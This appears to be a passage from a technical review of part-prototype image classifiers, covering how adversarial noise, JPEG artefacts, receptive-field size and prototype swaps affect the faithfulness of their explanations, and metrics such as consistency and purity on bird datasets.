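Designers can also extend the guarantees to the stage before the head. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) criticise part-prototype networks for relying entirely on feature space. Their model uses prototypes to predict labelled concepts such as "blond hair", then predicts the class from those concepts. It cuts the image into parts and encodes each part with the rest of the image masked, so pixels outside the part cannot affect its vector. It also turns each prototype into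 a picture and encodes that picture again, so the prototype contains no information that is missing from the picture. ProtoPNet offers neither guarantee, because its backbone processes the whole photograph before the head selects a patch.

Masking limits which pixels the encoder can use, but it doesn't show what the encoder responds to within those pixels. The guarantee also depends on dividing the image into parts. For CUB-200-2011, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the entire photograph as a single part, so the masking had no effect. The model identified 63.4 per cent of the birds, compared with 64.5 per cent for their unconstrained network.

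## Experiments that change the image or the prototypes

The guarantees of a prototype head apply only from the feature vectors onward, so they don't show whether a prototype's score depends on the part of the image that the explanation highlights. Researchers can test this by altering pixels and checking which scores change. They can also keep the images unchanged and replace the prototypes.

### Moving a match with faint noise

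Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on CUB-200-2011 with three backbones, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head correctly matches the head in a test photograph. They searched for noise, too faint for a person to see, that would make the same prototype match the bird's stomach.

Let $S$ be the grid positions of the original match and $T$ the positions where the researchers want the match to appear. The search looks for a change $\delta$ to the pixels of image $x$ that maximises

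$$\frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{u \in T} s_u(x + \delta) \; - \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{u \in S} s_u(x + \delta)$$

where $s_u$ is the prototype's similarity at position $u$. No pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The search method, projected gradient descent, takes 40 small steps that increase the difference and trims any change that exceeds the limit.

After the change, the head prototype scores higher on the stomach than it did on the head. The model still predicts the right species, so a user who checked only the label would not notice the mismatch.

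To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues randomly picked 200 correctly classified test images and attacked the five strongest prototypes in each. They counted an image as a success if at least one of the five moved. They also tried adversarial training as a remedy, which means training the model on images that already contain harmful noise. All figures are percentages.

| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under noise aimed at the label | Images where a prototype moved |
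|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

The success rates are somewhat generous because an image counts as a success if just one of five prototypes succeeds. If the five attempts on an image were independent, a success rate of 41 per cent per prototype would produce the 93 per cent for ResNet-34. Attempts on the same image probably succeed or fail together, so the true rate per prototype is likely higher than 41 per cent.

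Adversarial training reduces the problem by about two thirds but lowers accuracy by around 20 points, which few users would accept.

Noise of the same strength can also make the standard models mislabel every test image. Ordinary networks have this weakness too, so the experiment mainly shows that a prototype head doesn't remove it. It is poor evidence about explanations of unaltered photographs, because noise this carefully chosen doesn't occur by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues call the result "not overly surprising" and consider their other experiment, on image compression, more relevant in practice.

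### JPEG compression as a hidden cue

JPEG compression shrinks image files and leaves faint artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species to 20 per cent quality and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. A similar difference between classes could arise by accident if a hospital collected its healthy and diseased scans from different machines.

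They tested each model on photographs compressed in the same pattern as the training set, and on the original photographs. As a remedy, they trained new models on images that each had a 50 per cent chance of being compressed, whatever the species. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Backbone | Original training: compressed test | Original training: uncompressed test | Remedy: compressed test | Remedy: uncompressed test |
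|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

The photographs of the 100 uncompressed species are the same in both tests, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from the compressed species. If the two groups contain about the same number of photographs, accuracy on the compressed species fell by 71 percentage points with ResNet-18, 72 with ResNet-34 and 63 with VGG-19 when the artefacts were removed. These models had largely learned to recognise those species by their compression artefacts.

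This was hard to see in the explanations. For a compressed photograph, ProtoPNet showed a sensible match between two similar bird parts, with a high score. When Hoffmann and colleagues fed in the uncompressed version, the same prototype's score dropped sharply, although the two photographs look nearly identical to a person. In the images they examined, the order of the strongest prototypes also changed, so the compression had not simply scaled up all the scores.

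The experiment shows that a person can look at a convincing pair of crops and miss the feature that decides the label. It is not evidence that prototypes make a model more dependent on artefacts, because it included no black-box model for comparison, and an ordinary network would probably have learned the same cue.

The remedy reduces the accuracy gap between the two tests to less than two points. It also makes the similarities much less erratic, though not completely stable. But it requires someone to suspect compression first.

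### Why the highlighted box can mislead

ProtoPNet's box comes from an enlarged grid of similarities, so it reliably shows which pixels produced a similarity only if each feature vector depends mainly on the pixels at its own location in the image. The pixels that can influence a feature vector are called its *receptive field*, which is usually much larger than the box.

A 3 by 3 filter covers three pixels across. A second filter of the same size covers three outputs of the first, which together span five pixels. Each pooling step doubles the distance between neighbouring grid positions, so later filters widen the receptive field faster. At the last pooling step of VGG-16, the field is 212 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. Fields near the border extend past the edge of the image, so the average field covers 52.5 per cent of the image.

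*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* gives this average for VGG-16, about 70 per cent for VGG-19, and 100 per cent for most backbones in earlier prototype models. In a vision transformer, the receptive field is the whole image. A crop of the top five per cent of a similarity map may therefore leave out most of the pixels that could affect the score.

The position of the box also depends on the assumption that each location in the feature grid corresponds to the same location in the image. Suppose a network had an extra step that swapped the rows and columns of its feature grid. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity anywhere in the grid, so every score and label would stay the same. But a match at the top right of the image would produce a box at the bottom left, and nothing in the head's calculation would reveal the error.

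However, a receptive field only sets an upper limit on which pixels can influence a feature vector. Pixels near its centre usually have more influence than pixels at its edge, and in a trained network, most pixels in the field may have little or no effect. Experiments are needed to measure how much the box misleads in practice.

### Restoring and deleting pixels

One test starts with an image of random noise and restores the original pixels one at a time, beginning with those the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the image's similarity to the prototype should recover quickly.

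*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* applies this test to its own model, PixPNet, ranking the pixels either by ProtoPNet's enlarged map or by a map that spreads each similarity over its true receptive field. On VGG-19, the similarity returned to its original value after 92.9 per cent of the pixels were restored using the enlarged map, compared with 43.4 per cent using the receptive-field map. On VGG-16, the figures were 55.5 and 32.0 per cent. The enlarged map did worse on all ten backbones tested.

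These percentages depend on the model's sensitivity to noise as well as on the ranking. While part of the image is still noise, it can disturb the features, so a model that is sensitive to noise will recover late even with a perfect map. Comparing two maps on the same model is more reliable than using either percentage alone.

*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme et al., 2023) examines the same problem in ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with a deletion test, which measures how the similarity score falls as pixels are removed. It reports that two existing methods, SmoothGrad and prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), select more faithful patches than the enlarged map. SmoothGrad averages the gradient of the score over several noisy copies of the image, and PRP traces the score back through the network's layers to the pixels.

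PRP's advantage may not hold for every backbone. In PixPNet's restoration test on a shortened ResNet-18, PRP needed 25.4 per cent of the pixels and the enlarged map needed 96.8 per cent, but on a shortened ResNet-50 PRP needed all of them.

Xu-Darme and colleagues also used outlines of the birds to check whether patches fell on the bird or the background. They found that imprecise patches can make a model look biased when it isn't. For example, a box that includes a branch may make the model seem to rely on branches, even though the pixels that determine the score are all on the bird. A badly placed box can also hide a real bias.

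### A benchmark for spatial misalignment

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) developed a standard test for this question in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They find the strongest prototype in a photograph and draw a box around the highest ten per cent of values in its enlarged similarity map. Then they use projected gradient descent to lower the prototype's score by changing only pixels outside the box. If the score depended only on pixels inside the box, these changes would not affect it.

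They report four measures. *Location change* compares the box before the attack, $b$, with the box afterwards, $b'$, and *activation change* compares the prototype's highest similarity before and after, $s$ and $s'$:

$$\text{location change} = 1 - \frac{|b \cap b'|}{|b \cup b'|}, \qquad \text{activation change} = \frac{s - s'}{s}$$

*Rank change* counts how many prototypes of other classes overtake the attacked one. The last measure is the loss of accuracy.

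Sacha and colleagues also developed a two-part training method to reduce misalignment. *Masking augmentation* covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. For the *alignment loss*, the network processes each image a second time with everything outside the prototype's active region blacked out, and the loss penalises differences between the similarity maps from the two passes.

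The table gives their results on birds with ResNet-34. "Aligned" is the best variant of the new training for each model. All columns are percentages except rank change, which is a number of prototypes.

| Model | Training | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Original | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
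| ProtoPNet | Aligned | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | Original | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet | Aligned | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | Original | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool | Aligned | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | Original | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree | Aligned | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

(Janusz and colleagues reprint the original results in their ProtoQuant paper, but their ProtoTree row repeats ProtoPNet's figures in every column except location change.)

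All four original models fail the test to some degree. ProtoPNet's strongest similarity falls by almost a quarter, although no pixel inside the box changes. The percentages for location change can make the box's movement seem larger than it is, since a box 100 pixels wide that shifts sideways by 14 pixels already has a location change of about 25 per cent.

The attack is stronger than Hoffmann and colleagues' noise. It allows a total change of 0.4 per pixel, about thirteen times their limit if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A person might well notice changes of that size, so the results describe a bad case rather than typical behaviour.

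Wide receptive fields seem to be part of the cause. When Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with VGG-16, which has a narrower receptive field, ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7 to 7.0 per cent and its rank change from 13.5 to 1.2. Its accuracy loss fell less, from 8.2 to 6.1 points.

### Problems with comparing the scores

TesNet looks far more stable than ProtoPNet when stability is measured by activation change. Sacha and colleagues found that TesNet stayed about as stable without its special loss terms, so they suggest that the stability comes from its similarity measure. TesNet measures similarity by projecting feature vectors onto prototypes, while ProtoPNet uses the logarithm of a distance.

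Some of the difference may only reflect the scale of the scores. If the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 grows from 0.0015 to 0.0125, ProtoPNet's similarity falls from 6.5 to 4.4, an activation change of 32 per cent. The same movement lowers the cosine between the vectors from 0.9993 to 0.9938, or about half a per cent.

Rank change avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the prototypes, and TesNet does much better than ProtoPNet on it too. TesNet's advantage is therefore probably real, but smaller than the activation figures imply. Rank change is harder to compare between models with different numbers of prototypes, because a larger set has more that could overtake a given prototype. If ProtoPool has its usual 202 prototypes, its average rank change of 4.5 is about 2 per cent of them, whereas ProtoPNet's 13.5 is less than 1 per cent of its 2,000.

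The loss of accuracy is the hardest measure to interpret. If the box contains a bird's head, the attack can alter the rest of the bird. A good classifier should use those other parts too, so a change in its prediction does not necessarily mean the explanation is bad. An ordinary ResNet-34 would presumably lose accuracy as well, and testing one would show how much of the loss comes from the prototypes.

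### What the alignment training achieves

Alignment training did not lower any of the four models' accuracy on clean images, whereas adversarial training lowered ProtoPNet's by 20 points. The alignment loss increases training time by about 40 per cent because it requires a second pass through the network.

The training and the test build their regions in nearly the same way, so the alignment loss partly optimizes the model for this particular test. But masking augmentation, which doesn't use the prototype's box, produces much of the improvement on its own. It reduced ProtoPNet's activation change to 5.0 per cent and its rank change to 1.8. Accuracy after the attack was 77.0 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for the full method.

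Masking alone helps less on Stanford Cars, where it lowers ProtoPNet's activation change only from 28.4 to 28.3 per cent. The strongest version of the full method lowers it to 1.3 per cent and reduces the loss of accuracy from 10 points to about 1.5. Car parts may depend more on their surroundings, though the paper doesn't test why the two datasets differ.

The method has to change the backbone because that is where the surroundings enter the feature vectors. With a frozen DINOv2 backbone, a designer could train a head that avoids the most context-dependent features, but could not remove the context from the features.

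### Newer models on the same benchmark

Janusz and colleagues ran the benchmark on three newer models. The table uses the same units as before.

| Model and backbone | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT, transformer | 21.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 83.7 | 67.2 |
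| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 20.3 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.7 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 87.9 | 86.2 |

Every token in ProtoViT can depend on the whole image, yet the attack lowers its accuracy by only 2.6 points, a smaller drop than for any of the four original models on ResNet-34. Evidently, a network can use much less of the image than is available to it. ProtoViT's box still moves about as much as ProtoPNet's.

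Users can learn little about InfoDisent's decision from the match it displays. The box hardly moves and the strongest prototype keeps nearly all of its score, but accuracy falls by 16.5 points. The scores of other classes' prototypes must have risen enough to change the label.

ProtoQuant loses the least accuracy of these models. Janusz and colleagues take this as a sign that the codebook stabilises the model and preserves the backbone's ability to ignore the background. But their backbones had stronger training than the ResNet-34 in the older results, so it isn't clear how much the codebook contributes. An attack on the same backbones with their ordinary heads would separate the codebook's effect from that of the backbone training.

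The activation change of 0.07 per cent may be small only because of how ProtoQuant scales its scores. If the code multiplies cosines by 0.1, as the paper's printed formula does, instead of dividing by 0.1, the scores barely vary and almost no attack could produce a large activation change. Janusz and colleagues attribute the gap between their two backbones to the stability of global attention, which is surprising because global attention lets distant pixels affect every token.

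### PixPNet and a limited receptive field

A designer can also make the box accurate by building the network so that pixels outside the box can't affect the comparison with the prototype. PixPNet does this by cutting off a pretrained convolutional network at an intermediate layer, before the receptive fields grow too large. Each feature vector compared with a prototype then depends only on a known, limited square of pixels, and the explanation shows that square.

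PixPNet's designers chose where to cut the backbone by training many networks on a small subset of ImageNet and measuring accuracy at different layers. They looked for a range in which the receptive field was small enough to show a part but large enough to classify well. PixPNet also replaces ProtoPNet's final layer with a plain sum of the ten similarities for each class.

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports these accuracies on full bird photographs, all with ImageNet weights.

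| Backbone | Last layer used | Average field (% of image) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | Fourth pooling step | 8.3 | 72.9 |
| VGG-13 | Fourth pooling step | 9.7 | 75.3 |
| VGG-16 | Fourth pooling step | 15.7 | 76.4 |
| VGG-19 | Fourth pooling step | 22.8 | 77.1 |
| VGG-13 | Fifth pooling step | 33.5 | 78.1 |
| VGG-16 | Fifth pooling step | 52.5 | 79.8 |
| VGG-19 | Fifth pooling step | 70.4 | 80.1 |
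| ResNeXt | Third stage | 100 | 81.8 |

Shrinking the receptive field from the whole image to a tenth of it lowers accuracy by 6.4 points. Cutting VGG-16 at an earlier layer shrinks the field from 52.5 to 15.7 per cent of the image and lowers accuracy by 3.4 points on birds and 4.9 on cars.

The paper calls PixPNet the only prototype model that truly localises to object parts, but this is true only of the versions in the upper rows of the table. A receptive field that covers 70 per cent of a photograph is too large to isolate one part of a bird. In the VGG-13 version with a receptive field of 9.7 per cent, the field corresponds to a square about 76 pixels wide, which could plausibly hold a head or a wing.

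The table doesn't show how much a small field alone lowers accuracy, because cutting a network early also removes layers. A ResNet-18 cut after its second stage has an average field of 15.4 per cent, almost the same as the shortened VGG-16, but reaches only 57.2 per cent accuracy, so the remaining layers affect accuracy at least as much as the size of the field.

Training also affects accuracy. PixPNet on the full VGG-16 scores 79.8 per cent, more than five points above the tuned cosine ProtoPNet of Willard and colleagues on the same backbone and dataset. Comparing PixPNet with models from other papers would therefore understate how much the restriction lowers accuracy.

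### Proto-BagNets on retinal scans

BagNets keep most of the depth of a ResNet-50 but replace many of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so each feature vector depends on a smaller part of the image. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) puts a prototype head on a BagNet to detect drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina. Each feature vector depends on 33 by 33 pixels of a 496 by 496 scan, or 0.4 per cent of it. In an ordinary ResNet-50, each vector depends on a region 427 pixels wide.

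The model has five prototypes for healthy tissue and five for drusen. It averages the five best matches for each prototype, since drusen can appear in several places. The test set has 498 scans.

| Model | Field limited to 33 pixels | Prototypes | Test accuracy (%) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | No | 99.4 | 3 |
| ProtoPNet | No | Yes | 99.8 | 1 |
| BagNet | Yes | No | 98.8 | 6 |
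| Proto-BagNet | Yes | Yes | 96.8 | 16 |

(The numbers of errors follow from the accuracies and the size of the test set.)

Proto-BagNet makes about five times as many errors as ResNet-50, although Djoumessi and colleagues describe these accuracies as comparable. It also misses about 15 of the 248 scans with drusen, while ProtoPNet misses one. The small receptive field seems to account for few of Proto-BagNet's errors, because the BagNet without prototypes makes only six errors. The rest probably come from the prototype head and its extra penalties. Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that some of these design choices improve interpretability but reduce accuracy.

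The explanation held up when Djoumessi and colleagues tested it directly. They blacked out everything except the five best-matching patches for each prototype and ran the model again. Its AUROC went from 0.9918 to 0.9916. Ten prototypes with five patches each can cover at most 22 per cent of the scan, so removing at least 78 per cent of the pixels barely changed the AUROC.

They then blacked out the patches of one prototype at a time. Hiding patches that matched a drusen prototype lowered the predicted probability of disease by 0.42 on average in diseased scans. Hiding patches that matched a healthy prototype raised it by 0.27 in healthy scans. The patches affect the prediction in the direction the explanation implies.

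Drusen suit this design unusually well because a single deposit fits inside a 33-pixel square and is enough for a diagnosis. But distinguishing two sparrow species may require comparing the colour of the crown with the length of the tail, and no small square contains both. A prototype head can add evidence from separate squares, but it cannot check how the parts relate to each other.

### Local features from a large pretrained backbone

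PixPNet can reuse ImageNet weights because the early layers of a convolutional network work without the later ones. Cutting a vision transformer short doesn't keep its features local, since its tokens exchange information from the first attention layer on. The most accurate classifiers use transformers of this kind, such as DINOv2, as backbones.

Limiting attention to neighbouring tokens would keep the features local, but the backbone was pretrained without that limit and would probably need retraining. The backbone could instead process each piece of the photograph separately, much like Colamonaco and colleagues' masked encoding, though this would take one run per piece. DINO trains on crops of images, so its successors might handle isolated pieces reasonably well. A direct test would compare a linear probe on features from isolated pieces with one on ordinary DINOv2 patch features.

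For now, a strict guarantee means giving up the strongest backbones and their accuracy. PixPNet reaches 75.3 per cent on birds with a receptive field that covers about a tenth of the image, while Pardyl and colleagues' linear probe on DINOv2 reaches 90.4 per cent. Much of this 15-point gap comes from better pretraining rather than from context.

### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

The experiments above changed the image, but Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes. They took a ProtoViT that classifies bird species and replaced its prototypes with ones from photographs of cars. The altered model still classified birds with about 85 per cent accuracy. Ma and colleagues reported between 82.9 and 85.8 per cent for ProtoViTs with bird prototypes, depending on the backbone.

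This is a practical version of the earlier example in which a twig and a patch of sky distinguished cardinals from jays.

Baniecki and Biecek trained the model further as part of the exchange, which gave the classifier a chance to adapt to its new prototypes. The result therefore doesn't show that the original bird prototypes were arbitrary, or that a finished model would keep working if someone swapped its prototypes without further training. Measuring how much the original model depended on its own prototypes would require exchanging them and changing nothing else.

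The result shows that accuracy is not evidence that prototypes are meaningful, because a model can score about as well with prototypes that make no sense to a person as with prototypes that look right. A car beside a bird is easy to spot, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that a user who sees only small crops might miss the substitution. The same user would be even less likely to notice a prototype from the wrong part of a bird.

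## Tests against labelled object parts

If a prototype stands for a beak, its best match in a new photograph should fall on the beak. Researchers can check this on CUB-200-2011, which labels the positions of up to 15 parts in each photograph, such as the crown, throat, tail and left wing. Part-prototype classifiers train without these positions, so any agreement with them does not come from learning to reproduce the labels.

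### Consistency and stability

Huang, Xue and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2023), turned this idea into two scores. For *consistency*, they take every test photograph of a prototype's species, draw a box of fixed size around the prototype's best match, and list the labelled parts inside it. For part $i$ and prototype $j$ they compute

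$$a_{j,i} = \frac{\text{photographs with part } i \text{ in the box}}{\text{photographs with part } i \text{ visible}}$$

A prototype is consistent if its largest fraction exceeds a threshold. The model's score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a species has ten test photographs. The beak is visible in eight of them and inside the box in seven of those eight, a fraction of 0.875. The throat is visible in all ten and inside the box in six, a fraction of 0.6. The prototype passes because the beak's fraction is above the threshold. If another prototype's best fraction is 0.5, it fails, and a model with only these two prototypes has a consistency of 50 per cent.

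Dividing by the number of photographs that show the part allows for poses that hide it, but it also means a prototype can pass with very little evidence. If the left leg is visible in only one of the ten photographs and happens to be in the box there, its fraction is 1, regardless of the other nine.

*Stability* measures whether the box still contains the same parts after the researchers add noise to the photograph. Huang and colleagues also tried two stricter versions. One requires the boxes before and after the noise to overlap by at least 0.8 (their shared area divided by their combined area), so a sideways shift of more than a ninth of the box's width fails. The other uses noise designed to disturb the prototype by lowering the ten highest values in its similarity map and raising the ten lowest. The table gives stability in per cent on CUB with ResNet-34.

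| Model | Original test | Boxes must overlap | Noise aimed at the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.6 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8 | 35.1 | 26.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0 | 41.4 | 36.5 |
| ProtoPool | 57.6 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| TesNet | 65.4 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 72.1 | 70.4 | 60.8 |

When the noise targets the prototype, stability falls by half for ProtoPNet and by about a sixth for Huang and colleagues' model. The ranking hardly changes between tests, so stability is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute figure.

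A prototype also counts as stable if its box contains none of the bird, only sky for example, both before and after the noise. The list of parts is then empty both times.

Huang and colleagues' model is a revised ProtoPNet with an extra loss that penalises the network when the similarities between positions differ too much between the last feature map and an early layer. This should help keep each deep feature vector linked to its place in the image. On CUB with DeiT-Small, the model's consistency is 58.3 per cent, compared with 29.0 for TesNet and 12.3 for ProtoPNet. Its accuracy is also the highest of the three, at 84.6 per cent against 80.4 and 78.1, and beats the unconstrained baseline's 82.2. The three models rank in the same order for both consistency and accuracy on the other two sizes of DeiT, and on all five backbones that Huang and colleagues tested on PartImageNet. Taken alone,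 these results suggest that accurate prototype models are also consistent.

### Purity

Nauta and colleagues compared PIP-Net with older models by *purity*, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that contain the same labelled part. A patch is 32 by 32 pixels and contains a part if the labelled point falls inside it. If seven of the ten patches contain a beak, the prototype's purity is 0.7. A model's purity is the average over its prototypes.

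Purity therefore measures only a prototype's strongest matches, whereas consistency also includes weak ones. A prototype could have a purity of 1 and still match arbitrary places in most photographs.

If each of the ten patches contained one part chosen at random from 15, the average purity would be about 0.24. ProtoTree's purity of 0.14 is lower, which implies that many of its patches contain no labelled point.

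A prototype can score low and still be meaningful to a person. Nauta and colleagues mention prototypes for anything bright blue, for human skin and for tree leaves, none of which corresponds to a bird part.

They also tested PIP-Net on PartImageNet, which marks parts with outlines instead of points. They counted a patch as showing a part if it overlapped the part's outline, and they included every clear match instead of only the ten best. Purity was 92 per cent, but accuracy was 85 per cent, six percentage points below an ordinary ConvNeXt.

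### How much purity comes from fine-tuning

Janusz and colleagues report a purity of 0.47 for ProtoQuant. When they reran PIP-Net under conditions closer to ProtoQuant's, it scored about 0.35, compared with its published 0.93. Pardyl and colleagues later ran both models on DINOv2 without changing the backbone.

| Model and source | Training of the backbone on birds | Feature grid | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
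| PIP-Net, Nauta and colleagues | All layers | 26 × 26 | 0.93 |
| PIP-Net, Nauta and colleagues | All layers, before species labels | 26 × 26 | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net, Janusz and colleagues | Last stage only | 7 × 7 | 0.34 |
| PIP-Net, Pardyl and colleagues | None | 32 × 32, upsampled | 0.47 |
| ProtoQuant, Janusz and colleagues | Beforehand, then frozen | 7 × 7 | 0.47 |
| ProtoQuant, Pardyl and colleagues | None | 16 × 16, resampled to 32 × 32 | 0.25 |

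The two runs that produced 0.93 and 0.34 differ in both the grid and the amount of training. Janusz and colleagues list their rerun under frozen backbones, but they unfroze the last stage. The grid alone can affect purity. On a 26 by 26 grid, neighbouring patches are about 8 pixels apart, so a patch can be nearly centred on a labelled point. On a 7 by 7 grid they are 32 pixels apart, and when a beak spans two grid positions, the prototype may match at the one whose patch misses the labelled point.

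Pardyl and colleagues' run helps to separate the two causes because it combines a fine grid with a frozen backbone. PIP-Net's purity in that run was 0.47, only about a fifth of the way from 0.34 to 0.93. Fine-tuning therefore seems to matter more than the grid, although the run used a different network, DINOv2, and produced its fine grid by upsampling.

ProtoQuant's results show the same pattern. Its purity is 0.47 with a backbone trained on bird species before the codebook was built, and 0.25 with one that wasn't. Janusz and colleagues present the original 0.47, about equal to ProtoPNet's 0.46, as an achievement for a frozen backbone, but the backbone's earlier training on birds probably helped.

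Training on species labels also raises PIP-Net's purity from 0.60 to 0.93 in Nauta and colleagues' own experiment. Some of this rise may come from selection, because they average purity only over the prototypes the model uses, and training on labels gives many prototypes a weight of zero. If the discarded prototypes tend to match leaves or sky, the average rises even if no remaining prototype becomes purer.

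### Similar accuracy, very different prototypes

A species can have five consistent prototypes that all land on the same wing. Zhu and colleagues developed *distinctiveness* to detect this. They draw a box around the best match of each of a species' $K$ prototypes and measure the overlap of every pair, which is 1 if two boxes coincide and 0 if they don't touch:

$$\text{distinctiveness} = 1 - \text{average overlap over all } \tfrac{K(K-1)}{2} \text{ pairs and all test images}$$

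If two of three boxes coincide and the third doesn't overlap them, the pairwise overlaps are 1, 0 and 0, and distinctiveness is 67 per cent. Boxes scattered over the background would also score well. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a *comprehensiveness* score, which measures how well the matched regions together cover the object.

Their comparison of six heads on DINOv2 ViT-B/14 includes Huang and colleagues' model under the name EvalProtoPNet. All figures are percentages on CUB, with five prototypes per species.

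| Model | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3 | 63.8 | 12.0 | 88.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.8 | 80.4 | 10.3 | 88.1 |
| ProtoPool | 29.3 | 57.5 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| TesNet | 58.6 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 90.4 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 67.8 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 90.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 66.4 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 90.8 |

ProtoPNet and EvalProtoPNet differ by about two points in accuracy but by more than 66 in consistency. Almost none of ProtoPNet's prototypes consistently match the same part of the bird. The boxes of a species' five prototypes overlap by 88 per cent on average, so an explanation would list five nearly identical patches. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues show, the model's strongest matches are mostly in the background. ProtoPNet still classifies 88.2 per cent of the birds correctly, presumably because each DINOv2 patch vector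 can contain information about the whole image.

Deformable ProtoPNet has the second-highest stability in the table, although fewer than 3 per cent of its prototypes are consistent, which shows the weakness of stability as a measure.

A more accurate backbone doesn't always produce more consistent prototypes. TesNet is 1.4 points less accurate on DINOv2 ViT-S/14 than on the larger ViT-B/14, but its consistency is about nine points higher, at 67.8 per cent. Consistency also depends on the number of prototypes. On ViT-B/14, TesNet's consistency falls from 58.6 to 36.3 per cent when each species has three prototypes instead of five, while its accuracy barely changes.

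In Zhu and colleagues' ablation, adding a trained block to DINOv2 raises accuracy by thirteen points but consistency only from 63.7 to 66.4 per cent, so the prototypes were almost as consistent before the block learned to separate the species. When they trained the block with species labels alone, without the loss that keeps each patch close to its own prototype, consistency fell to 55.6 per cent and accuracy barely changed. Training on species labels can therefore make prototypes less consistent unless another term in the loss prevents it. PIP-Net keeps such a term throughout training, which may be why its purity rises once training with labels begins.

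### Retrieving the same part from other images

Purity and consistency test one prototype at a time. Pardyl and colleagues instead test whether a model's concepts, taken together, identify a part across categories. They take a labelled region, such as the head of an animal, and count how often each concept occurs in it. They then rank the labelled regions of all other images by how closely their counts match those of the first region. If the concepts represent parts, other heads should rank highest.

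On PartImageNet, DisParQ's top result is the same part in 79.7 per cent of searches. The best of the other label-free methods, ProtoQuant's codebook on the same DINOv2 backbone, reaches 79.2. A control that uses only which parts tend to occur together reaches 43.9, so both methods capture much more than the typical layout of an object. DisParQ's lead is clearer in mean average precision, which is higher when all the correct regions rank near the top. It scores 30.5 per cent, against 27.0 for PIP-Net before training on labels. On CUB, where the labels are points, DisParQ's top result is correct in 36.8 per cent of searches, against 30.9 for the best alternative.

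Getting the top result right is much easier than ranking all the regions correctly. An average precision of 30.5 per cent means that many regions that show the same part are far down the list, below regions that show other parts.

Training on class labels made both prototype models worse at this task. The share of searches in which ProtoQuant's top result was correct fell from 79.2 to 62.6 per cent, and PIP-Net's average precision fell from 27.0 to 21.1 per cent. A classifier benefits from distinguishing a dog's head from a cat's head, so a prototype that is good for classification is not necessarily good at detecting heads in general.

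### FunnyBirds: parts that researchers can remove

None of these measures tests whether the part affected the label. FunnyBirds, a dataset by Hesse and colleagues, allows such a test because its birds are drawn by computer. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail, and each of the 50 classes has a unique combination of these parts, chosen from 26 variants. Researchers know which parts distinguish two classes, and can redraw a bird without its wings to see how much the class score falls. In a real photograph they would have to cover the wings, and the score might fall only because the altered picture looks unlike the training data.

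To compare a prototype explanation with the effect of removing a part, Turbé and colleagues spread each prototype's contribution over the image. If $r_{d,n}$ is the contribution of prototype $n$ to class $d$, and $A_{u,n}$ is how strongly position $u$ is assigned to that prototype, the importance of the position is

$$I_{u,d} = \sum_n \frac{A_{u,n}}{\sum_{u'} A_{u',n}} \; r_{d,n}$$

The importances of the parts add up to the class score. If a prototype contributes 6 to the class score and is half assigned to the wing, it adds 3 to the wing's importance.

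They then scored four models on several properties of a good explanation. *Completeness* is how fully the explanation captures what produces the model's output, and *correctness* is how faithfully it represents the model's behaviour. *Target sensitivity* measures whether it picks out the parts known to distinguish the class. All scores run from 0 to 1.

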